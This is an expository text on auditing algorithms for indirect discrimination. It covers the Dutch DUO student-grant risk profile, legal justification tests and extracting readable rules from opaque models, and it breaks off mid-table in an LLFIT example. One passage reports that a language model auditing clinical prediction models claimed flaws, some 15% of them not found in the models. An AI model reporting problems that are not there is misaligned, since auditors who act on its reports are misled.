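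The bound can be far below the actual refusal rate, as it is for the invented lender with ten applicants. Two-thirds of the lender's southern applicants belonged to the minority, and four of its five minority applicants lived in the south. The lender refused half of its southern applicants. The bound gives a minimum refusal rate of 20% for minority applicants, but their actual rate was 60%, compared with 40% for all applicants. A bound below the overall rate therefore does not show that the lender treated the group fairly.

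In the German credit data, Ruggieri and colleagues could infer 390 rules with a lift of at least 4 after removing the protected characteristics. But they used the removed characteristics to calculate the links between proxies and groups, which gave them millions of precise facts. They expect a real auditor to have thousands at most, from surveys, experts or official statistics. When they used only facts about combinations of up to three attributes, the strongest rules they could infer were two with a lift of 2.45.

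The calculation is simpler for an auditor who has the model itself, because a rule in a model gives every case it decides the same outcome. γ is therefore 1, and the formula reduces to β1, the rule's coverage within the protected group. If the rules' conditions don't overlap, adding up this coverage for all the refusal rules gives the group's exact refusal rate. The auditor needs a table of how many group members meet each condition, but not the ethnicity of any individual.

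### Proxies that a reader would not suspect

Neighbourhood is an obvious proxy, but some proxies exist only in a narrow context. In the German credit data, being under 30 was a sign of being a non-single woman in one such context but not in the data as a whole. In the bank repayment records, Ruggieri and colleagues looked at clients with loans of 30 to 42 months in districts with high crime and unemployment. Among them, 25% of those whose district had only one or two cities had trouble repaying, compared with 6% of the group as a whole. A bank might turn this into a rule about the number of cities in a district, but every client the rule covered in this group was over 56, so it would have penalised older people.

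A rule can also disadvantage a group by favouring everyone else. Among single men who rented their homes, had worked for one to four years and wanted to buy a new car, all the national workers had a good rating, compared with 90% of all the men in this group. If half of these men were foreign workers, only 80% of the foreign workers had a good rating, so 20% had a bad one. That is twice the group's overall rate, or a lift of 2. The calculation is exact but sensitive to the share of foreign workers. If the auditor knows that share only to within half a percentage point, the guaranteed lift drops to 1.62.

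### How DUO scored students

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used three neutral-looking criteria to decide which students to investigate for fraud: type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DUO scored more than 350,000 students between 2012 and 2023. The case shows that an auditor can miss discrimination by only reading the rules. People wrote these rules, but the same applies to rules that a program learns from data.

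Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. In 2009 a newspaper reported that some students were claiming it while still living at home. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, a briefing from November 2024, describes the law that followed in December 2011. DUO no longer had to prove that a student lived with their parents, only that the student plausibly did not live at the registered address. It could also send inspectors to students' homes and impose fines. The developers of the risk profile relied on what they called experience and common sense, such as the reasoning that younger students were less likely to have left home.

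Each student got points for the combination of age and distance, with a small adjustment for some students. DUO multiplied the total by 1.2 for the lowest two levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the upper two levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. These are the scores for students aged 19 or 20, before any adjustment:

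| Distance from parents | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Vocational, levels 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 km, different postcode | 114 | 105 | 95 | 76 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 10–20 km | 48 | 44 | 40 | 32 |
| 50–500 km | 24 | 22 | 20 | 16 |

The table shows that a vocational student who lived 7 km from home was classed as high risk, while a university student of the same age who lived equally far from home was not. It does not show the students' ethnic groups.

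DUO employees chose which students to visit by going through the list, mostly looking at the higher scores, and applying additional criteria. Living with relatives or in a crowded home made a student more likely to be chosen, while living in student housing usually ruled out a visit.

DUO employees and lawyers raised concerns about discrimination over the years, but according to Amnesty International the agency did not investigate them adequately. In June 2023 journalists reported that 32 lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO, and that 367 of those students had a migration background. The education minister halted the algorithm and ordered DUO to select students at random. The consultancy PwC concluded that the system had indirectly led to discrimination (DutchNews.nl, 2024), and the government apologised in March 2024.

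### Statistics on migration background

At that point nobody had solid figures on the students' backgrounds, and researchers had relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied counts of students by origin for each stage of the process. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that DUO had asked to investigate, presents the results for 248,650 grant recipients in 2014 in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Students with a "non-European migration background" were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. The last column compares their rate with that of students of Dutch origin.

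| Stage in 2014 | Non-European share of students | Rate relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 22.0% | |
| Scored as high risk | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 times |

Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse. The education minister wrote that the bias seemed "even more pronounced than we thought".

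Two of the three criteria, education level and distance from parents, caused the disparity in the score. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of those in the lowest two levels of vocational education and 13% of those at university. They were 42% of the students who lived within a kilometre of their parents in a different postcode, and 11% of those who lived more than 50 km away. The third criterion, age, partly offset the disparity, because the profile gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background were overrepresented among those over 25. Someone reading the rules could have guessed that education was a proxy, but could not have worked out the net effect without these figures.

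Most of the disparity arose after scoring. Among students with a high-risk score, DUO employees were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced and suggests the written instructions may have contributed, since they excluded student housing from visits. An audit of the scoring rules alone would have found a ratio of 2.0 and missed the employees' selection, which raised it to 6.2.

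The choice of measure matters here as well. About 3.2% of students with a non-European background were selected for a check, compared with about 0.5% of students of Dutch origin. If avoiding a check counts as the favourable outcome, the disparate impact ratio is 0.97, and DUO easily passes the four-fifths rule because checks were so rare that almost everyone in both groups avoided one.

An audit's result can also depend on the year it examines. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, so an auditor who had only that figure might have cleared the profile. But DUO gave a score of zero to anyone whose parents' address it did not know, which was often the case for refugees and other immigrants. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, and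 DUO employees selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as those of Dutch origin.

DUO recorded a lot of misuse among these students, but it also checked them far more. Algorithm Audit concludes that the data cannot show whether these students misused the grant more often, because DUO's random samples were too small. The checks may also have been biased. Mohammed Elazizi told Amnesty International that he had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother, and that he combined his studies with an internship and a job as a taxi driver. DUO revoked his grant after three neighbours said they had never seen "a student" at the address. A learning method trained on DUO's findings would have treated decisions like this as proven misuse.

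In October 2024 a district court annulled DUO's decision to take away one student's grant, because the agency had used a discriminatory profile to select the student. The next month the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the profile and compensate the students, at a cost of €61 million.

### When a disadvantage is justified

EU law allows an organisation to justify a disparity like DUO's, so the disparity is not automatically illegal. Holstege and colleagues give the example of a Spanish pension rule that treated part-time workers differently. The EU Court of Justice found that the rule indirectly discriminated against women because they made up more than 80% of part-time workers in Spain.

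Once an auditor has found such a disadvantage, there are three questions to ask about the practice:

1. Does it pursue a legitimate aim?
2. Is it appropriate, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would a less harmful method do?

DUO had a plausible answer to the first question, since it was trying to stop people from claiming public money they were not entitled to. Its answer to the second was much weaker. Amnesty International found that the agency never substantiated or evaluated the profile, so it could not show that the criteria identified misuse. On the third, Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission concluded DUO had not sufficiently investigated alternatives. The obvious alternative was random selection, which the minister ordered as soon as the scandal broke.

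Amnesty International adds that the test is stricter for race. The European Court of Human Rights accepts a difference in treatment only for "very weighty reasons", so a neutral criterion that affects racial groups differently will almost always be indirect discrimination. Amnesty also argues that penalising vocational students was discrimination by social and economic position, which it wants the government to add to the protected grounds in Dutch equality legislation.

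A criterion can be relevant to an algorithm's aim and still be unjustified if the organisation doesn't need it. Cor Veenman, a scientist at the Dutch research organisation TNO, gives an example in its *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026). An algorithm that flags people who often pay in cash as possible money launderers looks neutral, but paying in cash is more common in some cultures. Even if cash payments have some connection with money laundering, the organisation would still have to show that it needs this criterion. Tilburg University's *Handreiking voor niet discriminerende algoritmes*, a handbook on non-discriminating algorithms, notes that the law does not forbid using postcodes in every case and recommends checking whether there are good reasons to use them.

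Dutch institutions disagree about whether any risk profile can pass the test. The country's highest court for benefits cases has allowed municipalities to use risk profiles against fraud because they are efficient. The education ministry planned to develop a new risk-based system for DUO. Amnesty International wants a ban with narrow exceptions. The state commission recommends that the government stop profiling and check either everyone or a random selection of people, which it argues would be easier to explain and would reduce the risk of expensive compensation. Random checks may find less misuse per visit, but DUO had no reliable evidence of how much less.

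### Auditing without group data

DUO did not know its students' origins. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* attributes this to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts the collection of sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The GDPR does not class sex and age as sensitive data, so an auditor can usually check for discrimination on those grounds. The EU's AI Act contains a possible exception for data strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still unclear how this fits with the GDPR.

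DUO sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, which matched them with information on origin and returned only totals. The totals covered 1,401 groups of students, including every combination of education, age and distance for the 2014 and 2019 recipients. Statistics Netherlands rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld those for very small groups. An auditor could therefore measure the profile's effect without seeing anyone's ethnicity, but could not study individual cases. The data also did not identify students whose grandparents were migrants, because Statistics Netherlands does not track this group.

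This works only if a statistics office holds the data and agrees to match it. PwC had to make do with migration figures by postcode and could not say with certainty whether DUO had treated similar students alike. Holstege and colleagues, some of whom work at Algorithm Audit, therefore tested a method that needs no group data at all. They re-audited DUO's scores by looking for clusters of similar students whom the profile flagged unusually often:

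1. The program starts with all the students in one cluster.
2. It picks the cluster in which being flagged as high risk varies most, and splits it into two by education, age and distance.
3. It keeps the split if both halves are large enough, then repeats the process until it can make no more splits.
4. The researchers check the differences on the 20% of students they had set aside, because a program that searches for differences will find some by chance.

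The researchers left out 34,050 students with an unknown risk score. The program divided the remaining 214,599 recipients from 2014 into three clusters. They then used the official statistics to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Students | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from home | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
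| Mainly higher professional students | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to home | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most flagged students also had the highest share of students with a non-European background, which is encouraging for the method. But the program never identified students with that background as a group. The last column comes from data that an auditor would not have. Without it, the auditor would know only that DUO flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, which the scoring table already shows. The program sorted students by the same three attributes that determined their scores, so it could find little else. It could be more useful for an opaque model or one with dozens of attributes, where nobody can read the pattern from a table.

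The most-flagged cluster is also a poor proxy for students with a non-European background. The researchers estimate that 41% of its members had such a background, and that it contained only about a third of all the students who did. Around half of those students were in the middle cluster. The redlining bound can't show that any of them were flagged in the most-flagged cluster, because the share of its members with a non-European background (0.41) and the share flagged (0.50) add up to less than 1. In principle, every flagged student in the cluster could have been of Dutch or other European origin.

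Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for experts, who would have to recognise that a cluster might correspond to a protected group and then look for evidence. They applied it only to the scores, so it could not detect the larger disparity that arose when DUO employees chose whom to check.

Leaving out students with unknown scores mattered more in 2019, when they made up over a fifth of recipients. The program found two clusters that year. DUO had flagged 46% of the students in the first and 17% in the second, and an estimated 36% and 14% of them, respectively, had a non-European background. This looks like the same pattern as in 2014, although across all recipients that year, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be flagged.

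## Extracting readable rules from an opaque model

DUO's scoring criteria fitted into a table that anyone could read, but many models have no such table. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees on each case. A person can read any one tree, but nobody can follow how 500 of them combine. An auditor therefore has to extract surrogate rules from such a model.

### Querying the model or taking it apart

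In the pedagogical approach, the analyst submits cases to the model, records the outputs and fits rules to them, without examining the model's internal workings. This works on any model, including one available only through a vendor's online interface. An early example is TREPAN, a 1995 method for extracting decision trees from neural networks.

The decompositional approach uses the model's internal structure. In a random forest, each path through each tree is already a rule. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes how a method called inTrees collects these paths, removes redundant conditions and builds an ordered list. It selects rules with the fewest errors, and breaks ties in favour of rules that cover more people and have fewer conditions. It takes each rule's conclusion from the recorded outcomes rather than the forest's votes, so the list can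 disagree with the forest. Neural networks are harder to take apart. RefAnn, a decompositional method for neural networks, works only on those with a single hidden layer (Sabbatini, Ciatto and Omicini, 2021, *GridEx*), so it can't be used on most modern ones.

An auditor with access to a model's structure can in principle copy the model exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns a forest into the smallest tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. But that tree may still be too large to read. Even checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

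### Fitting a small tree to a model's answers

The most common pedagogical method takes only a few lines of code. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for asking questions about a model's decisions, does it for a neural network. The steps are:

1. Choose the cases to put to the model, usually its training records.
2. Replace each recorded outcome with the model's own answer.
3. Fit a decision tree to those answers, with a limit on its depth, which is the number of questions on any path. The limit in the *ReasonX* example is three.
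4. Turn each path into a rule.
5. Compare the rules' answers with the model's on cases that played no part in the fitting.

Because of the second step, the tree learns what the model does, including its mistakes.

The lender with ten applicants and a secret decision tree illustrates the third step. The tree grants loans to applicants 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 and refuses the rest. CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, scores each possible question by how mixed the loan decisions remain on each side of the split. If a share p of the people on one side get a loan, the impurity of that side is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when all the decisions agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. The question's score is the average of the two impurities, weighted by the number of applicants on each side.

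| Question | Answers on each side | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 granted, 5 refused | 0.50 |
| Credit history | Yes: 5 granted, 1 refused. No: 4 refused | 0.17 |
| District | North: 3 granted, 1 refused. South: 2 granted, 4 refused | 0.42 |
| Income | High: 4 granted, 3 refused. Low: 1 granted, 2 refused | 0.48 |
| Group | Majority: 3 granted, 2 refused. Minority: 2 granted, 3 refused | 0.48 |

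CART's first question is about credit history. If the analyst allows only one question, each side takes its majority answer, and the result is "if no credit history, then refuse; otherwise, grant". These are the surrogate rules that got applicant 5 wrong. If the analyst allows three questions, the next two are about income and then district, and CART reproduces the secret tree exactly. The depth limit alone determines whether the auditor sees that the lender uses district.

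### GridEx and CReEPy

Some extractors treat each case as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and draw boxes in that space instead of growing a tree. Each box becomes a rule such as "if age is between 30 and 50 and income is between 20,000 and 40,000, then grant".

GridEx works from the top down, starting with one box around all the data and cutting it into equal slices along each feature. It drops the boxes that contain no data, and where a box contains too few cases, it generates random ones and runs the model on them. If the model's outputs within a box vary by more than a chosen threshold, GridEx cuts the box again, up to a set number of rounds. It also merges neighbouring boxes with similar outputs. The number of boxes can grow very quickly (cutting each of 11 features in two gives 2,048), so analysts can have GridEx cut the important features finely and leave the others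 whole.

Sabbatini and Calegari (2023) introduced CReEPy in *Unveiling Opaque Predictors via Explainable Clustering*. CReEPy replaces the recorded outcomes with the model's predictions, clusters the cases, and draws a box around each cluster, so the boxes depend on where the cases lie rather than on a regular grid. The boxes are nested, and CReEPy lists them in order, starting with the innermost.

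A CReEPy box has a range for every feature, so a full rule about 11 features would have 11 conditions. To shorten the rules, the user can supply a relevance score for each feature and a threshold, and CReEPy leaves features below the threshold out of the printed rules without changing the clusters. In a test on iris flowers, one threshold gave three rules about petal length, and a lower one gave three rules about petal length and width. Leaving features out is risky in an audit because gender could help shape a box and not appear in the printed rule. An auditor who receives CReEPy rules should ask what the threshold was.

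### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate rules agree with the model, while accuracy is the share in which an output matches the recorded outcome. Rules that closely copy an inaccurate model therefore have high fidelity and low accuracy.

The measured fidelity of a copy depends on which cases the analyst compares. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations of models, points out that a copy can score well on ordinary test data and still miss branches of a tree that no test case reaches. Some researchers therefore also measure fidelity on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. These inputs reach rare branches, but many describe people who could hardly exist.

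High-fidelity rules can also use different features from the model they approximate. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 ways of approximating random forests on 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real datasets. In one simulation, the method that best matched the forest's predictions used features that overlapped little with the forest's. A method that picks the forest's most typical tree often matched its features most closely. But that tree could be very long, it sometimes matched the predictions poorly, and it often used features that had no effect on the outcome. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement on predictions alone does not justify reading a surrogate's decisions as the forest's own. An auditor therefore can't determine whether a model uses gender just by checking whether gender appears in a high-fidelity set of rules.

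### The loan experiment

In *Unmasking the Shadows*, Sabbatini and Calegari (2024) tested whether extracted rules reveal discrimination that they had added to the data. They used a public dataset of loan applications with 480 complete records, from 394 men and 86 women. The lender had approved 278 of the men (71%) and 54 of the women (63%), a disparate impact ratio of 0.89.

The researchers changed approvals to refusals for 15, 30 or 45 of those 54 women (28%, 56% or 83%). They trained a random forest of 50 trees on each version of the file and extracted rules from each forest with CART, GridEx and CReEPy. The three extractors had the same fidelity in each version.

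| Approvals flipped | Ratio in data | Women the model approves | Men the model approves | Ratio in model | Fidelity | Gender in rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 72 of 86 | 333 of 394 | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |
| 15 (28%) | 0.64 | 58 of 86 | 336 of 394 | 0.79 | 0.99 | No |
| 30 (56%) | 0.40 | 5 of 86 | 336 of 394 | 0.07 | 0.97 | Yes |
| 45 (83%) | 0.15 | 1 of 86 | 335 of 394 | 0.01 | 1.00 | Yes |

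With 56% flipped, CART produced this list:

1. If bad credit history, then refuse.
2. If female, then refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The problem in these rules is obvious. With 83% flipped, the rule about women moved to the top, but the two lists make identical decisions because the rules that swapped places are both refusals. The new order therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that gender had become the main factor and credit history a secondary one. An auditor should not judge how serious discrimination is from the order of such rules.

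With 28% flipped, all three extractors produced rules equivalent to "if bad credit history, then refuse; otherwise, approve", as they had for the original data. Sabbatini and Calegari write that this result agrees with the model's disparate impact ratio, and they label the model fair, although the ratio was 0.79, just below their fairness threshold of 0.8.

The approvals show what the rules missed. The model approved 58 women, 14 fewer than the model trained on the original data, while it approved three more men. A later paper on the same file gives the share of each sex with a good credit history, which works out at 338 men and 72 women. The extracted rules approve all of them:

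| | Men approved | Women approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 28% flipped | 336 of 394 (85%) | 58 of 86 (67%) | 0.79 |
| Extracted rules | 338 of 394 (86%) | 72 of 86 (84%) | 0.98 |

The rules must therefore disagree with the model about at least 14 women and two men, or 16 of the 480 applicants, so fidelity across the whole file can't exceed 0.967. The reported 0.99 probably comes from the 72 applicants the researchers held back for testing, where a single disagreement gives 0.986. Measuring fidelity separately for women would have given a warning.

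The rules missed these women because each branch of a tree gives the majority answer. Suppose CART had split the applicants with a good credit history by gender. If all the women the model approved had good credit, as seems likely, it approved 58 of the 72 in the women's branch. That branch would have given the answer "approve", the same as the men's, so the split would have changed nothing. A rule describing the 14 refused women would need further conditions to separate them from the other 58. The researchers had limited CART to two splits on any path. They had set GridEx to divide the most relevant feature into three, the next into two and the others not at all, so its rules could include at most two of the 11 features.

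The forest itself seems to have followed majorities too. After 15 flips, the data contained 39 approved women and the model approved 58. After 30 flips, the data contained 24 and the model approved only five. A model can therefore reduce the discrimination in its training data up to some point and amplify it beyond that. The extracted rules changed just as abruptly, from showing no sign of gender to refusing every woman.

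### Counting the people each rule decides

Rules that don't include gender can still burden women through proxies, so an auditor also needs to know whom each rule affects. Sabbatini (2026), in *A Fairness-Oriented Visual Extension for the PSyKE Platform*, adds a heatmap for this purpose to PSyKE, a Python toolkit that contains the extractors above and prints their rules in the logic programming language Prolog. (Other methods learn a logic program directly.) The user specifies the groups. Each row of the heatmap is a rule, each column is a group, and each cell is the share of group c that rule r decides:

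cell (r, c) = members of group c whom rule r decides / all members of group c

Every person counts under one rule only, so each column adds up to 100%.

Sabbatini tried it on the Adult dataset, a file of census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The opaque model made its prediction from the 150 most similar people in the training data. CART extracted three rules from it, with a fidelity of 0.91:

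| Rule | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| If education score is 12.5 or less, then low income | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| If male, then high income | 25.3% | 0% |
| Otherwise, low income | 0% | 22.5% |

The disparate impact ratio was 0.358 in the data, 0.066 in the model and 0.000 in the rules. The model discriminated far more than the data did, but it still predicted a high income for some women, while the rules predict it for none. The majority answer is probably the cause here too. If the model predicts a low income for most highly educated women, the tree predicts it for all of them. Extraction therefore exaggerated the disparity, whereas it hid one in the loan experiment with 28% flipped. An auditor who relied on these rules would claim that the model excludes women completely, which its owner could easily disprove.

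Sabbatini considers a set of rules fair if the cells in each row are similar, and writes that a set with an uneven heatmap is always biased. This is wrong, because the rows depend on how someone has written the rules. The rule that approves everyone with a good credit history can be split in two without changing a single decision:

| Rule | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Original:** if good credit, then approve | 85.8% | 83.7% |
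| **Split:** if good credit and male, then approve | 85.8% | 0% |
| **Split:** if good credit and female, then approve | 0% | 83.7% |

Every applicant gets the same decision under the split version as before, even though it looks like extreme discrimination. A tree can produce such rows on its own whenever it divides people by a feature that correlates with gender and then gives both sides the same outcome. Adding up the rows that have the same outcome before comparing the columns fixes this and gives each group's approval rate. If these rates differ, the rules produce unequal results for the groups, although the organisation may still be able to justify the difference.

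Sabbatini accepts that a heatmap can look even when the rules are biased. It can also look even when the rules seem fair but the model they came from is biased. A heatmap of the rules from the loan model with 28% flipped would show approval rates of 86% and 84%, because it counts the rules' approvals, not the model's.

### When extractors disagree about the same model

Another experiment on the Adult data shows how much the result can depend on the extractor. Sabbatini and Calegari (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Knowledge Distillation via Symbolic Knowledge Extractors*, applied four extractors to each of four opaque models. One model was a neural network with a disparate impact ratio of 0.174. For some people, changing only their recorded sex changed the network's prediction. ITER, in the table below, is an older algorithm that starts with small boxes and expands them.

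| Rules extracted from the network by | Ratio | Do any predictions depend on sex? | Ratio with sex barred from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.645 | No | 0.675 |
| GridEx | 0.596 | No | 0.596 |
| CReEPy | 0.000 | Yes | 0.566 |
| ITER | 0.000 | Yes | 0.586 |

An auditor who saw only the CART or GridEx rules would wrongly conclude that the network ignores sex, while one who saw only the CReEPy or ITER rules would wrongly conclude that it never predicts a high income for a woman. Comparing the rules' accuracy does little to reveal these errors, since it ranges only from 77% to 81%. It is therefore worth running several extractors and, where they disagree, changing people's sex in the model's input to see whether its predictions change.

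The paper also reports how many people's predictions change with their sex, but these figures are unreliable. One set of CART rules uses sex only for people with an education score above 12.5, who make up about a quarter of the dataset. Changing everyone's sex could therefore affect at most about a quarter of the predictions, yet the paper reports 57%.

The researchers mainly aimed to produce fairer rules by excluding sex from the extraction. CART skips it when choosing a question, GridEx and ITER don't divide the data by it, and CReEPy ignores it when forming clusters. None of the 16 resulting sets of rules depended on sex, but their disparate impact ratios were between 0.52 and 0.77, all below 0.8. Sabbatini and Calegari attribute this to proxies for sex. Their figures are also not entirely consistent for one set of rules, about education and age, where the table gives a ratio of 0.71 but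 the heatmap implies 0.90.

The researchers intend these rules to replace the opaque model, and they accept that fidelity may fall when the rules depart from its unfair decisions. Barring sex from the rules is counterproductive in an audit of the original model, because the rules then can't reveal that the model uses it.

### Searching for the unfair decisions directly

An ordinary extractor summarises all of a model's decisions, so its rules can miss a small number of unfair ones. *CORTEX* (2025) extracts rules through a cost-sensitive tree, which can give some errors more weight than others. In principle, an auditor could give more weight to errors on women the model refused, so that the rules reflect those decisions better.

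Another response is to fit the rules to a different question. REMI, a system that Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) present in *Fairness Invariants*, looks for rules about when a decision changes with the protected characteristic:

1. For each person, it creates a counterpart with a different protected characteristic and adjusts any other attributes that must change as a result.
2. It asks the model about both and labels the pair fair if the answers agree and unfair if they differ.
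3. It fits a tree to these labels instead of the decisions.
4. It turns the branches with a high proportion of unfair pairs into rules.

The researchers tried this on a small hiring program that uses only years of experience and the rank of an applicant's college. Ethnicity affects college rank in the simulated population, so changing an applicant's ethnicity can indirectly change the decision. Among 30,000 applicants, REMI found 2,250 for whom the decision changed. The tree gave 97 rules that covered 98% of them. One rule, which covered 301 cases, described applicants with about 12 to 15 years of experience from colleges within a narrow range of ranks.

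This approach would suit the loan model with 28% flipped, because that model took gender as an input. If a model doesn't take the protected characteristic as an input, using REMI requires knowing how the characteristic affects the other attributes, which is also a difficulty for causal situation testing. The 97 rules are also a lot to read, even though each one points to a specific problem.

Large language models can also do the querying. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra could submit invented patients and see the predictions, and it audited each model three times. Liu and Yang had planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a predicted risk that was too low for a subgroup of patients. These flaws did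 not involve discrimination, but a model that gives inaccurate predictions for a subgroup poses a similar problem for an auditor.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 24 runs with a misjudged subgroup, although each subgroup held only 6% to 13% of patients. However, the prompt named the kinds of problem to look for. All three failures were on the model with the smallest planted reversal of a risk factor. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. These formulas accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for formulas that an analyst fitted. They imitated the models closely but were not readable, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. For two neural networks, giving GPT-6 Astra the internal weights as well as query access raised the variation accounted for only from 94.7% to 95.1%.

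However, the language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check against the audited model, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these described a real but very small effect, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the audited model. A script written for the three kinds of flaw found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check, although its design made that almost certain. An auditor who uses a language model in this way should have a program test each reported problem on the audited model before anyone acts on it. This requires only more queries and no data about outcomes.

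## Learning a logic program that reproduces a model's decisions

CART, GridEx and CReEPy keep their rules short by allowing some disagreement with the model. Learning from Interpretation Transition (LFIT) instead adds rules until they reproduce the model's decision on every record it is given.

LFIT is a form of inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for logical rules that cover positive examples and exclude negative ones. The user can also supply background knowledge, such as which postcodes are in the south. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues point out that most other machine learning represents data as lists of numbers and learns functions, whereas inductive logic programming represents data as logical rules and learns relations. A learned rule can therefore link two people, as in "if the applicant's referee works for the company, then interview".

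Rule-learning programs need ways to narrow their search because there are so many possible rules. *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* (Cropper and Cerna, 2025) does this by skipping rules that contain a redundant condition or cannot exclude negative examples. Removing redundant conditions doesn't change any decisions, but it can affect an audit. In "if pregnant and female, then refuse", "female" is redundant, but without it the rule no longer names the protected group.

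### Multi-valued rules and what LFIT guarantees

*Learning from Interpretation Transition* (Inoue, Ribeiro and Sakama, 2014) introduced LFIT for systems that change over time, such as networks of genes that switch each other on and off. LFIT takes pairs of consecutive states and learns rules that lead from the first to the second. In an audit, a person's attributes replace the first state and the model's decision replaces the second.

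Ribeiro, Folschette and colleagues (2021), in *Learning any memory-less discrete semantics for dynamical systems represented by logic programs*, present GULA, the most general LFIT algorithm. It learns multi-valued rules, in which each variable has a fixed set of possible values instead of just true and false. For example:

decision = grant ← credit history = yes ∧ income = high

The arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". A variable can appear only once in the condition, and the rule can't link one applicant to another, so LFIT is less expressive than other inductive logic programming methods.

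One rule dominates another if both have the same conclusion and the second includes every condition of the first. The rule above dominates "if credit history, high income and south, then grant" because it reaches the same conclusion with fewer conditions. LFIT prefers the dominant rule.

Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic AI for XAI*, who applied LFIT to recruitment, describe three properties of the rules it learns:

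1. **Every observation is explained.** For each record, at least one rule matches the person's attributes and gives the recorded outcome.
2. **No rule contradicts an observation.** If a rule matches a record, its conclusion must have occurred for someone with exactly those attributes.
3. **No condition can be dropped.** Removing any condition would make the rule contradict a record.

If people with identical attributes always get the same outcome, every rule has a confidence of 100%. Otherwise, the second property guarantees much less. *LFIT with Unknowns* (Ribeiro et al., 2024) describes a rule's conclusion as a "potential outcome", meaning something that can happen when the rule's condition holds.

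In the lender's past decisions, applicants 4, 9 and 10 look identical once the group column is deleted, but the lender approved applicant 4 and refused applicants 9 and 10. "If high income, then grant" and "if no credit history, then refuse" are now both valid LFIT rules, and both match all three applicants. A conflict like this shows an auditor that something missing from the attributes, in this case the applicant's group, affected the decisions.

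GULA finds every rule that satisfies the second and third properties, which takes too long when there are many variables. Its creators consider it practical for up to about a dozen variables. Ribeiro, Folschette and colleagues introduced a faster algorithm, PRIDE, in *Polynomial Algorithm For Learning From Interpretation Transition*. PRIDE finds only enough rules to explain all the records. On networks of 13 on-off variables, GULA took 5.6 seconds and PRIDE took 0.5. With 15 variables, PRIDE took 1.6 seconds, while GULA had not finished after 1,000. With 23 variables, PRIDE took 32 seconds.

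### Deriving the rules for four applicants

Suppose an auditor has the secret tree's decisions on only four of the lender's ten applicants:

| Applicant | Credit history | District | Income | Group | Tree's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | north | high | majority | grant |
| 5 | yes | south | low | majority | refuse |
| 6 | yes | south | high | minority | grant |
| 10 | no | south | high | minority | refuse |

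PRIDE handles one outcome at a time. For "grant", it could proceed as follows:

1. It picks an applicant who got a loan, say applicant 6, and starts with a rule that has no conditions and so grants everyone a loan.
2. This rule wrongly matches applicant 5. PRIDE adds a condition that applicant 6 meets and applicant 5 does not. It can choose between "high income" and "minority". Suppose it chooses "high income".
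3. The rule still matches applicant 10, who differs from applicant 6 only in credit history, so PRIDE adds "credit history".
4. It tries to drop each condition. Without "high income" the rule would match applicant 5, and without "credit history" it would match applicant 10, so PRIDE keeps both.
5. It sets aside all the applicants whom the rule explains, here 1 and 6, and would repeat the process for any others who got a loan.

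PRIDE then does the same for "refuse". The result could be program A below. But the algorithm does not specify which condition to choose when several would work. If PRIDE chooses "minority" in step 2 and makes similar choices later, it produces program B.

| Applicant | Explanation in program A | Explanation in program B |
|---|---|---|
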